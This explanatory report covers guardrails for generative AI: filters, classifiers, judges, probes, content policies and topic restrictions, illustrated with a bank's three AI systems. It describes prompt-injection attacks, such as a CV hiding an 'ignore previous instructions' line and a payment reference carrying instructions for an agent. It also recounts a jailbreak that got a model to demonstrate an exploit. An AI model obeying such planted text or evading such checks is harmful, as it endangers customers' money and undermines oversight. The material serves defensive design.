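# Guardrails for generative AI systems: configuration, testing and requirements by risk tier

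## What a guardrail is

A guardrail is a check around a generative AI model, a program that produces text, code or images on request. It inspects what goes into the model or what comes out, and it can block that content, change it or send it elsewhere. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) describes the usual forms: lists of banned phrases; classifiers; another model that judges whether an output is acceptable; and, where a model can run code or operate other software, a monitor that inspects each action and can stop the run. A classifier is a program that assigns content to a category, such as "weapon" or "not a weapon", usually with a score.

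Guardrails exist because nobody can fully predict what a language model will write. Ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that a model's behaviour comes from training instead, and that a new input can produce a surprise even when it closely resembles the training examples. Filters outside the model are also convenient, because a company can update them without retraining the model and use one set for many products (Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes growing use of such filters together with models trained to be safe, but adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate.

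The running example is a bank with three AI systems. All three use language models that the bank rents from an AI company.

- **System A** is a drafting assistant for staff. It writes letters and summarises reports, and an employee reads the result before it goes anywhere.
- **System B** is a public chatbot on the bank's website. It answers questions about accounts, cards and loans from the bank's own product documents.
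- **System C** is an agent, meaning a model that can act through other software. It can change a customer's account details and make payments.

A bad draft from A usually wastes some of an employee's time. B can mislead a member of the public, and C can send a customer's savings to a stranger. The AI company that built the model is the developer. The bank is the deployer, the organization that uses the model in a product or service. One firm can be both, as when an AI company runs its own chat service.

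### The path of a request

Suppose a visitor asks system B whether she can take money out of a fixed-rate account early. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of her question. This prompt contains the bank's standing instructions, such as to answer only questions about its products and to be polite. The software then searches the product documents and adds the passages that seem relevant, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one long text and writes a reply, which appears on the visitor's screen.

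System C runs the model in a loop. In Rescorla's account, a program around the model, called the agent wrapper, sends it the customer's request and a list of tools with a description of each. A tool is any function that the wrapper can run on the model's behalf, from looking up a balance to sending money. To use a tool, the model writes a specially structured reply that names it. The wrapper then runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary reply. "Pay my electricity bill" might produce a call that looks up the bill, a call that sends $84 to the power company, and a closing sentence for the customer. The model's payment request passes through ordinary software before any money moves, so the bank can put a check there.

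| Point on the path | What a check there can inspect | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's text, before the model receives it | B: a request for investment advice |
| Retrieved documents | The passages that the search found | B: a leaflet for a product the bank has withdrawn |
| Tool call | The tool's name and the details the model filled in | C: the payee and amount of a payment |
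| Tool result | What the tool returned, before the model receives it | C: a payment reference that a stranger wrote |
| Output | The final reply, before the user sees it | A: another customer's account number in a draft letter |

Vendors divide the path differently. Microsoft's Foundry, a platform for building AI products, offers checks at four of these points but not on retrieved documents. According to its documentation, the two tool checks are in preview and are only for agents. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five kinds of check, including one for retrieved documents and one that steers a conversation over several turns. NVIDIA describes input and output checks as the most common. The Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies that Microsoft also publishes, has eight points. One covers the full context just before each model call, and others cover the agent's startup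 and shutdown.

Where the bank applies guardrails matters a good deal for C. If it filtered only user input and output, it would inspect the customer's request and the agent's closing sentence but not the payment. Microsoft's guided set-up for agents can therefore add "action validation" to reduce the risk of unintended actions.

Documents and tool results also bring in text from people other than the bank and its customer. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model will process and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. David C attributes the weakness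 to the way language models predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He thinks it may therefore never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely. At the bank, a fraudster could send a customer one cent with instructions for the agent in the payment reference, then wait for C to list recent transactions. OWASP, a non-profit body that ranks software security risks, kept prompt injection in first place in its 2026 list for language-model applications, SC Media reports.

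### Definition and neighbours

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Formally, an assessment function takes content *X*, which may be the user's prompt, the model's response or features of the model's internal activity, and returns "allow" or "block". If it returns "block", the user receives a stock refusal instead of the model's response.

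A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to do what its safeguards should prevent. It succeeds against a guarded system only if the guardrail returns "allow" and the model writes the harmful answer; both are required.

This definition is a little narrow for a system like C, since *X* must also cover a proposed action. Guardrails can also do more than block. AWS's *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses* mentions putting a disclaimer before a reply, and Microsoft's specification lets a policy warn, redact or escalate. To cover all of these cases, a guardrail can be defined more broadly as a check outside the model's own answer-writing that inspects content or an action and can change what happens to it. Guardrails include input filters, which check what the model receives, and output filters, which check what it produces.

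Safety training falls outside the definition because it adjusts the model's weights until the model itself tends to refuse certain requests. A user who reads "Sorry, I can't help with that" often cannot tell whether the model or a filter wrote it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same distinction between controls inside the model and "wrapper-level filters" around it. These filters are modular and easy to update, but their coverage depends on a fixed list of categories and a finite set of labelled examples, so they can miss subtle harms or harms in other languages.

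Access permissions determine in advance which tools and data a system can reach. System B has no payment tool, so no input can make it send money, and inputs don't need to be checked for attempts to make it do so. But permissions don't adjust to what happens during a session. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the workplace chat service Slack, which an agent can safely use to post a meeting summary unless it has already read a confidential document in the same session. A check on the tool call can take the earlier reading into account if the surrounding software passes along the session history.

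Monitoring after the fact can inspect everything, but it comes too late to change the event. David C recommends logs detailed enough to show suspicious activity, perhaps with the full inputs and outputs of the model and its tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed calls may expose them early. But if the bank reads the log on Monday, a payment made on Saturday has already gone through. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also places guardrails at deployment and monitoring after it. Amer and colleagues use "monitor" differently, only for software that watches actions live and can stop them, which is a guardrail in the sense above.

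### Three hard cases

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while the model is working. Wang and colleagues count such methods as guardrails, including JBShield, which looks for differences in a model's internal states between jailbreak prompts and harmless queries. Their classification seems right even though a probe appears to sit inside the model it checks, because the probe writes no part of the answer and leaves the weights unchanged. But a probe is a guardrail only if its score can stop the reply, not if the score is just recorded for research. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so the bank could not attach one to a closed model that it rents over the internet, though the developer could.

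Now take a rule that exists only in the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* describes a banking chatbot whose system prompt contains a limit of $5,000 a day on a user's transactions. Suppose that system C has the same line and nothing else enforces it. The line is not a guardrail. It is one more piece of text that influences what the model writes, and no separate check compares the payment with the limit. Microsoft's verdict on such instructions is that they are useful but "aren't enforceable", because they share a single stream with user input, tool results and possibly an attacker's text. OWASP recommends an independent system that inspects the output instead, and says that limits on authority must not depend on the model at all. (OWASP also uses "guardrails" loosely on the same page, for restrictions written into a system prompt. Many people do.)

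The $5,000 limit becomes a guardrail if the bank moves it to its payment server. The server adds the proposed payment to the day's total and refuses it if the sum exceeds the limit, regardless of what the model wrote, even if someone manipulated its output. The bank probably had this limit before it had any AI, and its engineers would call it a transaction control. OWASP also lists authorisation checks separately from guardrails. The limit still meets the definition above when C's payments run through it, because it inspects an action from outside the model and can stop it.

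It is also an unusually dependable guardrail, for a reason that Amer and colleagues prove. If a model can produce any finite text, a check on its output can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if an algorithm can decide, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it. No such algorithm exists for idealised rules about whether a statement is true or what a program will do when run. The proof does not establish how often a check will err in ordinary use, or rule out exact enforcement in other cases. A monitor that sees each action in advance and can stop it enforces a rule exactly whenever an algorithm, such as adding up a day's payments, can decide which sequences of actions break the rule.

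The server enforces the limit exactly, but that doesn't ensure the customer's safety. A $4,900 payment to a fraudster is under the limit, so it passes. To catch it, the bank needs another check on whether the customer asked for the payment, and that check will sometimes be wrong because it has to interpret language.

### Errors and dual use

Those errors come in two kinds. A false positive is permitted content that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is forbidden content that it lets through. Suppose the bank forbids system B to give investment advice, which AWS mentions as a topic its customers can block. If a visitor asks what an index fund is, which B is allowed to explain, and the filter blocks the question, that is a false positive. If another visitor describes his pension and asks where to move it, and B tells him, that is a false negative. A filter can eliminate false negatives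 by blocking everything or false positives by passing everything, so a figure for one kind of error means little without a figure for the other.

Some requests are hard to classify even for a careful human reader, because the knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Rescorla applies the term to AI models in cybersecurity, where the ability to find flaws in software helps both defenders and attackers. At the bank, "How do fraudsters get past identity checks?" is a routine question when a fraud investigator types it into system A. When an anonymous visitor types the same question into system B, the visitor may be a worried customer or a fraudster. Even a better classifier cannot tell which from the text alone. The bank can find out who is asking, or it can decide whether it would rather risk refusing a customer or helping a fraudster.

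### The organisational sense of the word

Laws and policy papers, however, often use "guardrail" to mean a duty on an organisation, such as keeping records, testing a system before release or naming a responsible person. The mandatory guardrails that Australia's government proposed in 2024 are duties of this kind. Burt and colleagues, at the company Luminos.AI, use the word only for filters, and they warn lawyers against treating filters as a complete strategy for managing risk. A filter may miss plausible but wrong financial guidance, for example, because it contains no banned word. They also recommend testing, monitoring and documentation, which are much the same activities that a policy paper might call guardrails.

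Because "guardrail" has two meanings, a report that guardrails are in place can be true even when one kind is missing. A bank could keep excellent records about system C without inspecting the system's payments, or inspect every payment and keep no records. From here on, "guardrail" means a check that inspects content or an action and can change what happens to it, unless the text says it means an organisational duty.

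## Content policies and topic restrictions

A guardrail that inspects language needs a written rule for which content to stop, called a content policy. "Do not help with cyberattacks" might be enough for a sensible employee, but it is too vague for a program to apply to most messages near the boundary. For example, one user might ask how a famous piece of ransomware spread, and another might paste in some code and ask whether it has security flaws. Both questions are dual use, and the rule doesn't specify whether to block them.

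### Turning a rule into a policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contains a usable template. The guide accompanies gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that labels content according to whatever policy its user supplies. OpenAI divides a policy into four parts:

- instructions, which fix what the model must do and the exact form of its answer;
- definitions of the key terms;
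- criteria, which list both what violates the policy and what does not;
- four to six short examples with their correct labels, from both sides of the boundary and close to it.

OpenAI advises against using words such as "generally" and "usually" in content policies. It also recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict and sending ambiguous cases to a person.

A policy can also grade violations. In OpenAI's sample policy on spam, level 0 includes messages that look like spam but could be legitimate, such as a badly formatted "click here". Unsolicited advertising without deception is level 2, pyramid-scheme bait is level 3, and phishing is level 4, which also triggers escalation. Each message gets two grades, one for spam in the text and one for a request to produce spam. A request for a sales message with ten links gets 0 for its text and 2 for what it asks for.

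Berlin and Swanda (2026), who work on AI security at Cisco, similarly separate intent from content for all kinds of harm in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a colleague shows intent even if the model refuses. A user who innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread may receive harassing content that other people wrote. Berlin and Swanda point out that deployers differ in whether they need to track intent or content. The bank might only need to keep harmful content off system B's public page, while for system A it might also want a record of an employee who keeps asking for such content.

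### Anthropic's four cyber categories

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a detailed four-category policy for the classifiers that check cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5.

| Category | Examples | Reason for the boundary | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Attackers gain far more than defenders | Block |
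| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), exploit development, security assessments of payment systems | Professionals do this work daily; who does it and with what authority separates it from crime | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Use tends towards defence | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
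| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, log analysis, taking malware apart to study it | Little or no chance of abuse | Allow |

The reason for the first boundary does not fully fit everything the boundary covers. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise evading detection and copying data out of a network, but it prohibits both because they can do great harm and are common in real attacks. The second boundary depends on who is asking, so Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the blocks on some other Claude models for professionals it has vetted.

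The cyber policy explicitly does not cover fraud and scams without malware or another cyber element, theft from cryptocurrency wallets, or defeating the "are you human?" tests on websites. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of these and does not consider others harmful. The policy therefore prohibits a phishing email that delivers malware, but a letter that tricks a pensioner into a bank transfer falls under some other policy. The bank can't rely on a "cyber" filter to cover this kind of fraud, which is probably the crime it worries about most.

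Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives an earlier, less detailed definition of prohibited use as activities that are "almost always used maliciously", with two examples. Someone labelling requests from that definition alone would have to guess how to classify evading detection. A developer can also avoid some hard distinctions by blocking a broader category. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that block dual-use biology along with clearly harmful biology. At launch they also blocked many requests that were almost certainly benign, and Anthropic later adjusted them to allow more of those requests.

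Finding software flaws is the hardest activity to classify, and it appears in more than one category. Anthropic's policy treats finding a flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find it and high-risk if they can't. Asking about historical flaws is benign. Anthropic doesn't want to block all flaw-finding because it thinks defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports, a view it attributes to the security community and the US government. It does block the automatic generation of exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw.

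This test is hard to apply because it compares the flaw with what other models can do, and a request doesn't contain that information. "Check this file for security problems" is the same sentence whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts would notice. The right label also changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same jailbreak would give the attacker nothing today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

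This was in dispute within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that many less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration. Anthropic therefore calls the case borderline. That seems right under the policy, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody could have reached it from Fable 5's output without running the other models. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

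### How often labellers disagree

Classifiers are trained and tested on labelled examples, but people who apply the same policy often label the same example differently. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators chose between "allow", "warn", "review" and "refuse" for 27,819 items in a dataset that combined images and text, and they agreed 85.5% of the time.

People agree less about whether content breaks a rule when the content is close to the line. In *BabelSafe* (2026), ten annotators judged each item with the relevant rule in front of them. Their individual judgments matched the dataset's label 88.1% of the time for simple queries, but only 72.6% for model responses that were deliberately close to the line. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, and 27.5% of the labels changed between safe and unsafe. Because these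 were hard cases, that figure shouldn't be read as the error rate of ordinary labels.

Raw agreement can also flatter the labellers when nearly everything is permitted. Suppose two bank employees each flag 5% of system B's messages and never flag the same one. They still agree on 90% of messages. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

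Chance agreement here is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The employees agree slightly less often than two people flagging 5% at random would. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the annotators in *Paved with True Intents* reached 0.55.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models also gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of samples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset.

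Berlin and Swanda attribute much of this to short definitions. They had one model label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. Pairs of definitions disagreed on 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000 for non-violent crime, but on only 3 to 20 for hate speech, because most definitions capture its boundary in a sentence. A team that adopts someone else's "non-violent crime" filter may well be enforcing a different rule from the one it intends.

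Berlin and Swanda replace the paragraph-length definition of each category with a much longer document, which they call a constitution. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. They have models from several vendors apply a draft, treat each disagreement as a sign of a gap in the text, and add a ruling to close it. On real ChatGPT conversations, paragraph-length definitions produced 2 to 66 disagreements between models per 1,000 conversations. With constitutions, the strongest models had fewer than 3. People using the same long documents agreed less often than models did. For non-violent crime, three human labellers did not all agree on 301 conversations per 1,000, compared with 84 for three models. Berlin and Swanda think 300 lines is more than a person can keep in mind while labelling.

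The method probably finds gaps, but models can all agree and still be wrong. Berlin and Swanda also revised the documents until the models agreed, which gives the models some advantage in a comparison based on unanimity. A person at the bank still has to decide what the rule should be.

### Built-in categories or the deployer's own text

There are two main ways to give a classifier a policy. The older way is to train it on a fixed taxonomy, a set of harm categories chosen by its builder. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a classifier with 28 built-in categories, from dangerous weapons to unlicensed financial advice. Its input lists the categories only by name, because it learned the standards behind them in training. This is fast, but a deployer who disagrees with a standard has no text to edit.

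The alternative is to give a language model the policy along with the content each time. gpt-oss-safeguard works this way, as does DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), which was built for rules that vary between businesses. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard combines the two approaches by also accepting new or amended categories at run time.

Most published results use F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged items that were really forbidden). A low value for either lowers the score, and a perfect score is 100. Hoover and colleagues also built DynaBench, a test with business-specific rules that their training data did not include. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) later ran similar comparisons in *UNIGUARD*, using DynaBench and PolicyGuardBench, another test with externally supplied policies.

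| Test and who ran it | F1 |
|---|---|
| DynaBench, Hoover and colleagues | DynaGuard-8B 73.1; LlamaGuard3 (fixed taxonomy) 13.1 |
| DynaBench, Pham and colleagues | DynaGuard-4B 75.5; Qwen3Guard-4B (a general safety classifier) 70.4; LlamaGuard3 13.2 |
| PolicyGuardBench, Pham and colleagues | PolicyGuard-4B (trained for policy violations) 87.6; LlamaGuard3 59.5; DynaGuard-4B 59.3; Qwen3Guard-4B 8.0 |
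| New shop rules added at run time, *YuFeng-XGuard* | YuFeng-XGuard 91; gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 77 |
| Existing categories widened or narrowed, *YuFeng-XGuard* | YuFeng-XGuard 75; gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 67 |

A second team reproduced the 60-point lead on DynaBench, but it doesn't carry over to PolicyGuardBench, where DynaGuard and LlamaGuard3 are level. A deployer therefore can't conclude from results on one benchmark that a classifier will follow policies in general. Alibaba's figures suggest that adding a rule is easier than changing an existing one. When the test widened or narrowed existing categories, YuFeng-XGuard's precision was 0.65, so about a third of what it flagged was permitted under the amended policy.

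One explanation is that these models partly ignore the policy and rely on what they learned about harm in training. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting only the rule that a conversation broke, which made "safe" the correct answer. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in just 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found a similar weakness in image classifiers, which often kept their decision about an image when the policy changed. Before launch, the bank could remove a rule and check whether the guardrail stops blocking content that only that rule prohibited.

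Even the strongest models struggle to apply long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on policies averaging about 20 rules each, asking them to name exactly the rules that a conversation violated. GPT-5.5 did best, succeeding in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions for others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts, so that the model could not rely on familiar ideas of harm. Exact matching is a strict standard, since a model that found only two of three violations would fail the test but still block the conversation. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% suggests that exceptions make policies harder to apply, and real policies contain many of them.

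In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested models on several policies at once. The 120b model got every label right for 46.3% of inputs, slightly ahead of the much bigger gpt-5-thinking at 43.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that models that classify by reading a policy are slow and costly to run on all content.

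Sources differ on how long a policy should be, and the workable length seems to depend on the model, so a deployer has to test it. OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens, very roughly 300 to 450 English words, and says this comes from early testing. Berlin and Swanda gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20B their full constitutions, and on most measures it stayed within the range of the strongest models. But GPT-5.4 Nano, a small general-purpose model, disagreed with the reference model about ten times as often as larger models in the same family did.

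Many deployers will want both kinds of classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes using small, fast classifiers to pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, then a policy-reading model to apply a detailed taxonomy to it. The bank could likewise use an off-the-shelf filter for violence or hate speech and write its own policy text for rules specific to banking.

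### Restricting the subject

A topic restriction limits a system by subject, whether or not the content is dangerous. If system B explains how to prune roses, it harms nobody, but the bank pays for the answer. Other restrictions protect the bank from liability. Hoover and colleagues mention Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered, and their example rules include "Do not give discounts" and "Do not discuss religion".

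The bank can write a list of forbidden topics or a list of permitted ones. A forbidden list lets through everything its author failed to think of. If the list names investments, politics and rival banks, system B will still write a visitor's history essay. A permitted list can block acceptable messages. If it names accounts, cards and loans, it stops the essay, but it may also stop "thank you" and "can I talk to a human?" Forbidden lists suit systems with a wide job, such as drafting assistant A, and permitted lists suit those with a narrow one, such as B.

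Amazon Bedrock, AWS's platform for building AI products, lets deployers list "denied topics" to block. The deployer gives each topic a name, a short definition and optionally some sample phrases. AWS advises against defining a topic by exception, as in "everything except medical information", so a deployer who wants a list of permitted topics needs a different tool.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, can limit a chatbot to certain topics or block certain topics. A developer writes example messages for each type of request, such as "asks about loan rates" or "asks about politics", and a script for what the chatbot should do next. When a message arrives, the toolkit finds the examples closest in meaning, a language model uses them to identify the type of request, and the toolkit follows the matching script. NVIDIA also offers a model trained to label each message on-topic or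 off-topic, based on a description of the chatbot's subject.

Training such a detector requires conversations that drift off topic. For *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024), Rebedea and colleagues at NVIDIA generated artificial dialogues and inserted turns in which the user tries to pull the chatbot away from its subject. The drift can be gradual, as when a visitor asks system B about a loan for a holiday, then asks which month is cheapest for Portugal, then asks for a hotel in Lisbon. A detector that receives only the last message might catch the hotel request but would have more trouble with "and which month is cheapest?", which could still be about the loan.

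A deployer also needs the detector before launch, when there is no real traffic to learn from. To address this, Chua, Chan and Khoo of GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, had a language model invent many system prompts, along with user messages that did or didn't fit them. In their 2024 paper, they trained small classifiers on this data to decide whether a message was relevant to its system prompt. The system prompt in effect becomes the list of permitted topics, so the same detector can serve another chatbot without retraining. It also caught jailbreaks and harmful requests, which makes sense because few of those relate to a chatbot's job. It is unclear how well results on invented messages carry over to real ones. Real visitors write "rate??" or describe a divorce before asking about a joint account. The bank should collect messages like these from its call centre and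 add them to the test.

### A topic policy for system B

Here is a short policy for the public chatbot, following OpenAI's template but with the examples still to come.

> Read the visitor's latest message and the conversation so far. Return exactly one label: PERSON, ANSWER or REDIRECT.
>
> PERSON: a complaint about the bank; a report of fraud or a lost card; difficulty making payments; any sign that someone may be in danger.
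>
> ANSWER: how the bank's accounts, cards and loans work, including fees, rates and terms; how to use the website; greetings and thanks.
>
> REDIRECT: advice on investments or tax; other companies' products; anything the other two labels do not cover.
>
> "Advice" means a recommendation or calculation that depends on the visitor's own circumstances. A fact printed in the product documents is not advice.
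>
> If several labels fit, choose PERSON first, then ANSWER, then REDIRECT. If it is unclear whether PERSON fits, choose PERSON.

"Do you deduct tax from my savings interest?" is labelled ANSWER because the product documents contain the answer. "How much tax will I owe on it?" is labelled REDIRECT because the answer depends on the visitor's income. A denied topic called "tax" would probably have blocked both. The policy works less well if the visitor asks both questions in one message. ANSWER takes priority, so the whole message reaches the model, which may then calculate the tax. Reversing the priority would block a question the bank is willing to answer. It is better to keep the order and also apply the definition of advice to the output.

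The policy sends a complaint such as "You charged my card twice and nobody picks up the phone" to a member of staff. A forbidden list without an entry for complaints would pass it to the model, and so would a permitted list that includes cards. The model might then promise a refund, as Air Canada's chatbot did. "Your savings rate is a joke, what is it now?" is harder to classify. The policy's last line sends it to a person, which wastes an employee's time and annoys a visitor who only wanted a number. The bank could add this message to the policy as an example labelled ANSWER. Before adding examples, two employees should separately label a hundred real messages, because the ones they disagree about are the best candidates.

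The last visitor writes, "I've lost my job, I can't pay the loan and I can't see a way out." Loans are a permitted subject, so a plain permitted list would let system B reply with the late-payment fee. A separate self-harm filter might block the message with a stock refusal, which could be worse. YuFeng-XGuard's built-in mental health category, for example, covers content that glorifies suicide or discourages people from seeking help. This customer is doing neither, but a classifier could easily mistake the message for such content. The policy returns PERSON, and that label has to override the harm filter too. The bank must build that order into the software that combines its checks, because a sentence in one classifier's policy has no effect on another classifier. It must also decide what the customer gets when no staff are at work. A fixed message with a crisis line's number, written in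 advance by someone qualified, is safer than anything the model might compose.

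## How filters and classifiers decide

System B now has a written policy, but a program still has to apply it to every message. Suppose a visitor writes, "I have $80,000 in my pension. Which of your two funds should I put it in?" Under the policy, this is a request for advice. Four main types of guardrail could check for it: word lists, small classifiers, language-model judges and probes. Each of the first three handles meaning better than the one before, but also costs more to run. Probes are the exception because they cost very little, but they need access to the model's internals.

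### Word lists and patterns

The cheapest filter compares the text with a list of banned words or patterns and outputs either "match" or "no match". It costs almost nothing to run, and an engineer can always find out why it blocked something. But it doesn't account for meaning. If the bank bans "invest", the filter misses the pension question, which doesn't contain the word, and blocks "How do I close my investment account?", which B should answer. If the bank adds "fund", the filter catches the pension question but also blocks questions about refunds, unless it matches whole words only.

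Patterns work much better when the forbidden content has a fixed form. Most payment card numbers have 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit. To test a number, a program doubles every second digit, starting with the one next to the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds the results to the remaining digits, and for a real card number the total is divisible by 10. Only one random number in ten passes, so a filter on system A's drafts can ignore most order numbers of the same length. It still misses a card number spelled out in words.

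### Small trained classifiers

A trained classifier is often a small language model with its last step changed to output a score for each category instead of the next word. Pham and colleagues built theirs from a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model processes the text, a pooling layer takes a weighted average of the model's results for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a final layer turns that average into probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe".

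The amount of computation depends mostly on the model's size. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. By this rule, this classifier needs about 1.2 billion operations per token, and a judge with 30 billion parameters needs fifty times as many.

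A small classifier would probably catch the pension question if its training examples included similar ones. Such a classifier tends to miss cases that look different from its training data, even when the harm is the same. Pham and colleagues rewrote each of 1,000 safety cases as a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a log of one or several agents at work. After they trained their model on these, its F1 on tests in unfamiliar formats rose by 45 points on average. This matters for system C, whose record of tool calls doesn't look much like a chat.

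A classifier's confidence scores can also be misleading. If a classifier is 90% confident about each of a hundred messages, it should be right about roughly 90 of them. Researchers check this by sorting messages into bins by confidence, comparing each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps. For every public guardrail that Pham and colleagues tested, the average gap was more than 30 percentage points on at least one unfamiliar format. If the bank blocked messages that scored above 0.9 and sent those between 0.5 and 0.9 to its staff, it might be relying on scores that are a poor guide to how likely the classifier is to be right.

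### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that receives the content and a question about it, such as "Does this message ask for advice, as defined above?" Policy-reading models such as gpt-oss-safeguard work this way.

The software could simply read the judge's answer, but then it would lose the information about how close the decision was. Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software can take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and ignore the rest:

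score = exp(LL(Yes)) / (exp(LL(Yes)) + exp(LL(No)))

LL is the log-likelihood, the natural logarithm of a token's probability, and exp turns it back into the probability. Suppose that for the pension question the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 (LL = −1.20) and "No" 0.35 (LL = −1.05). The score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35) = 0.46. If the bank blocks messages that score above 0.5, this one passes.

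The other 0.35 of probability went to other tokens, some of which may be different spellings of the same answers. *Granite Guardian* (2024) therefore adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" among the most likely tokens, and does the same for "No". If lower-case "yes" had 0.20 and "no" had 0.05, the score becomes 0.50 / 0.90 = 0.56, and the bank blocks the message. Someone who uses a hosted judge model may have to calculate this from incomplete data. According to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek disclosed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

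*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes a filter for images, adds two settings to the formula:

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

A temperature T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With α = 0, probabilities of 0.90 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No" give a score of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.81 at T = 2. The α term matters most when the judge gives most of the probability to words other than "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has 0.02 and "No" has 0.01, the plain formula gives 0.67, which looks fairly confident. With α = 0.1 and T = 1, the score is 0.52, which better reflects the weak evidence for either answer.

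The judge can also choose among more than two answers. The first token that *YuFeng-XGuard* writes stands for one of its risk categories, and that token's probability is the score, so a deployer can set a separate threshold for each category. The decision is fast because it needs only this one token, and the model writes an explanation only on request.

A judge that reasons before it answers is slower but can perform much better. In Alibaba's test with newly added shop rules, the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B had an F1 of 49 when it answered at once and 92 when it reasoned first. YuFeng-XGuard did about as well without reasoning, probably because Alibaba had trained it on changing rules.

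Judges are the most expensive design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that checking all traffic with a model as capable as the guarded one could double the cost of a service. In their tests on cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models, the smallest judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, missed 55% of harmful requests placed inside very long prompts, while the larger Flash missed 6%. Flash also flagged 14% of short, harmless security questions that experts had chosen because they resembled attacks. Like any other language model, a judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection.

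### Probes

A probe computes a score from numbers that the guarded model has already produced. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe, a linear one, multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The sum *z* is called a logit, and 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)) turns it into a score between 0 and 1.

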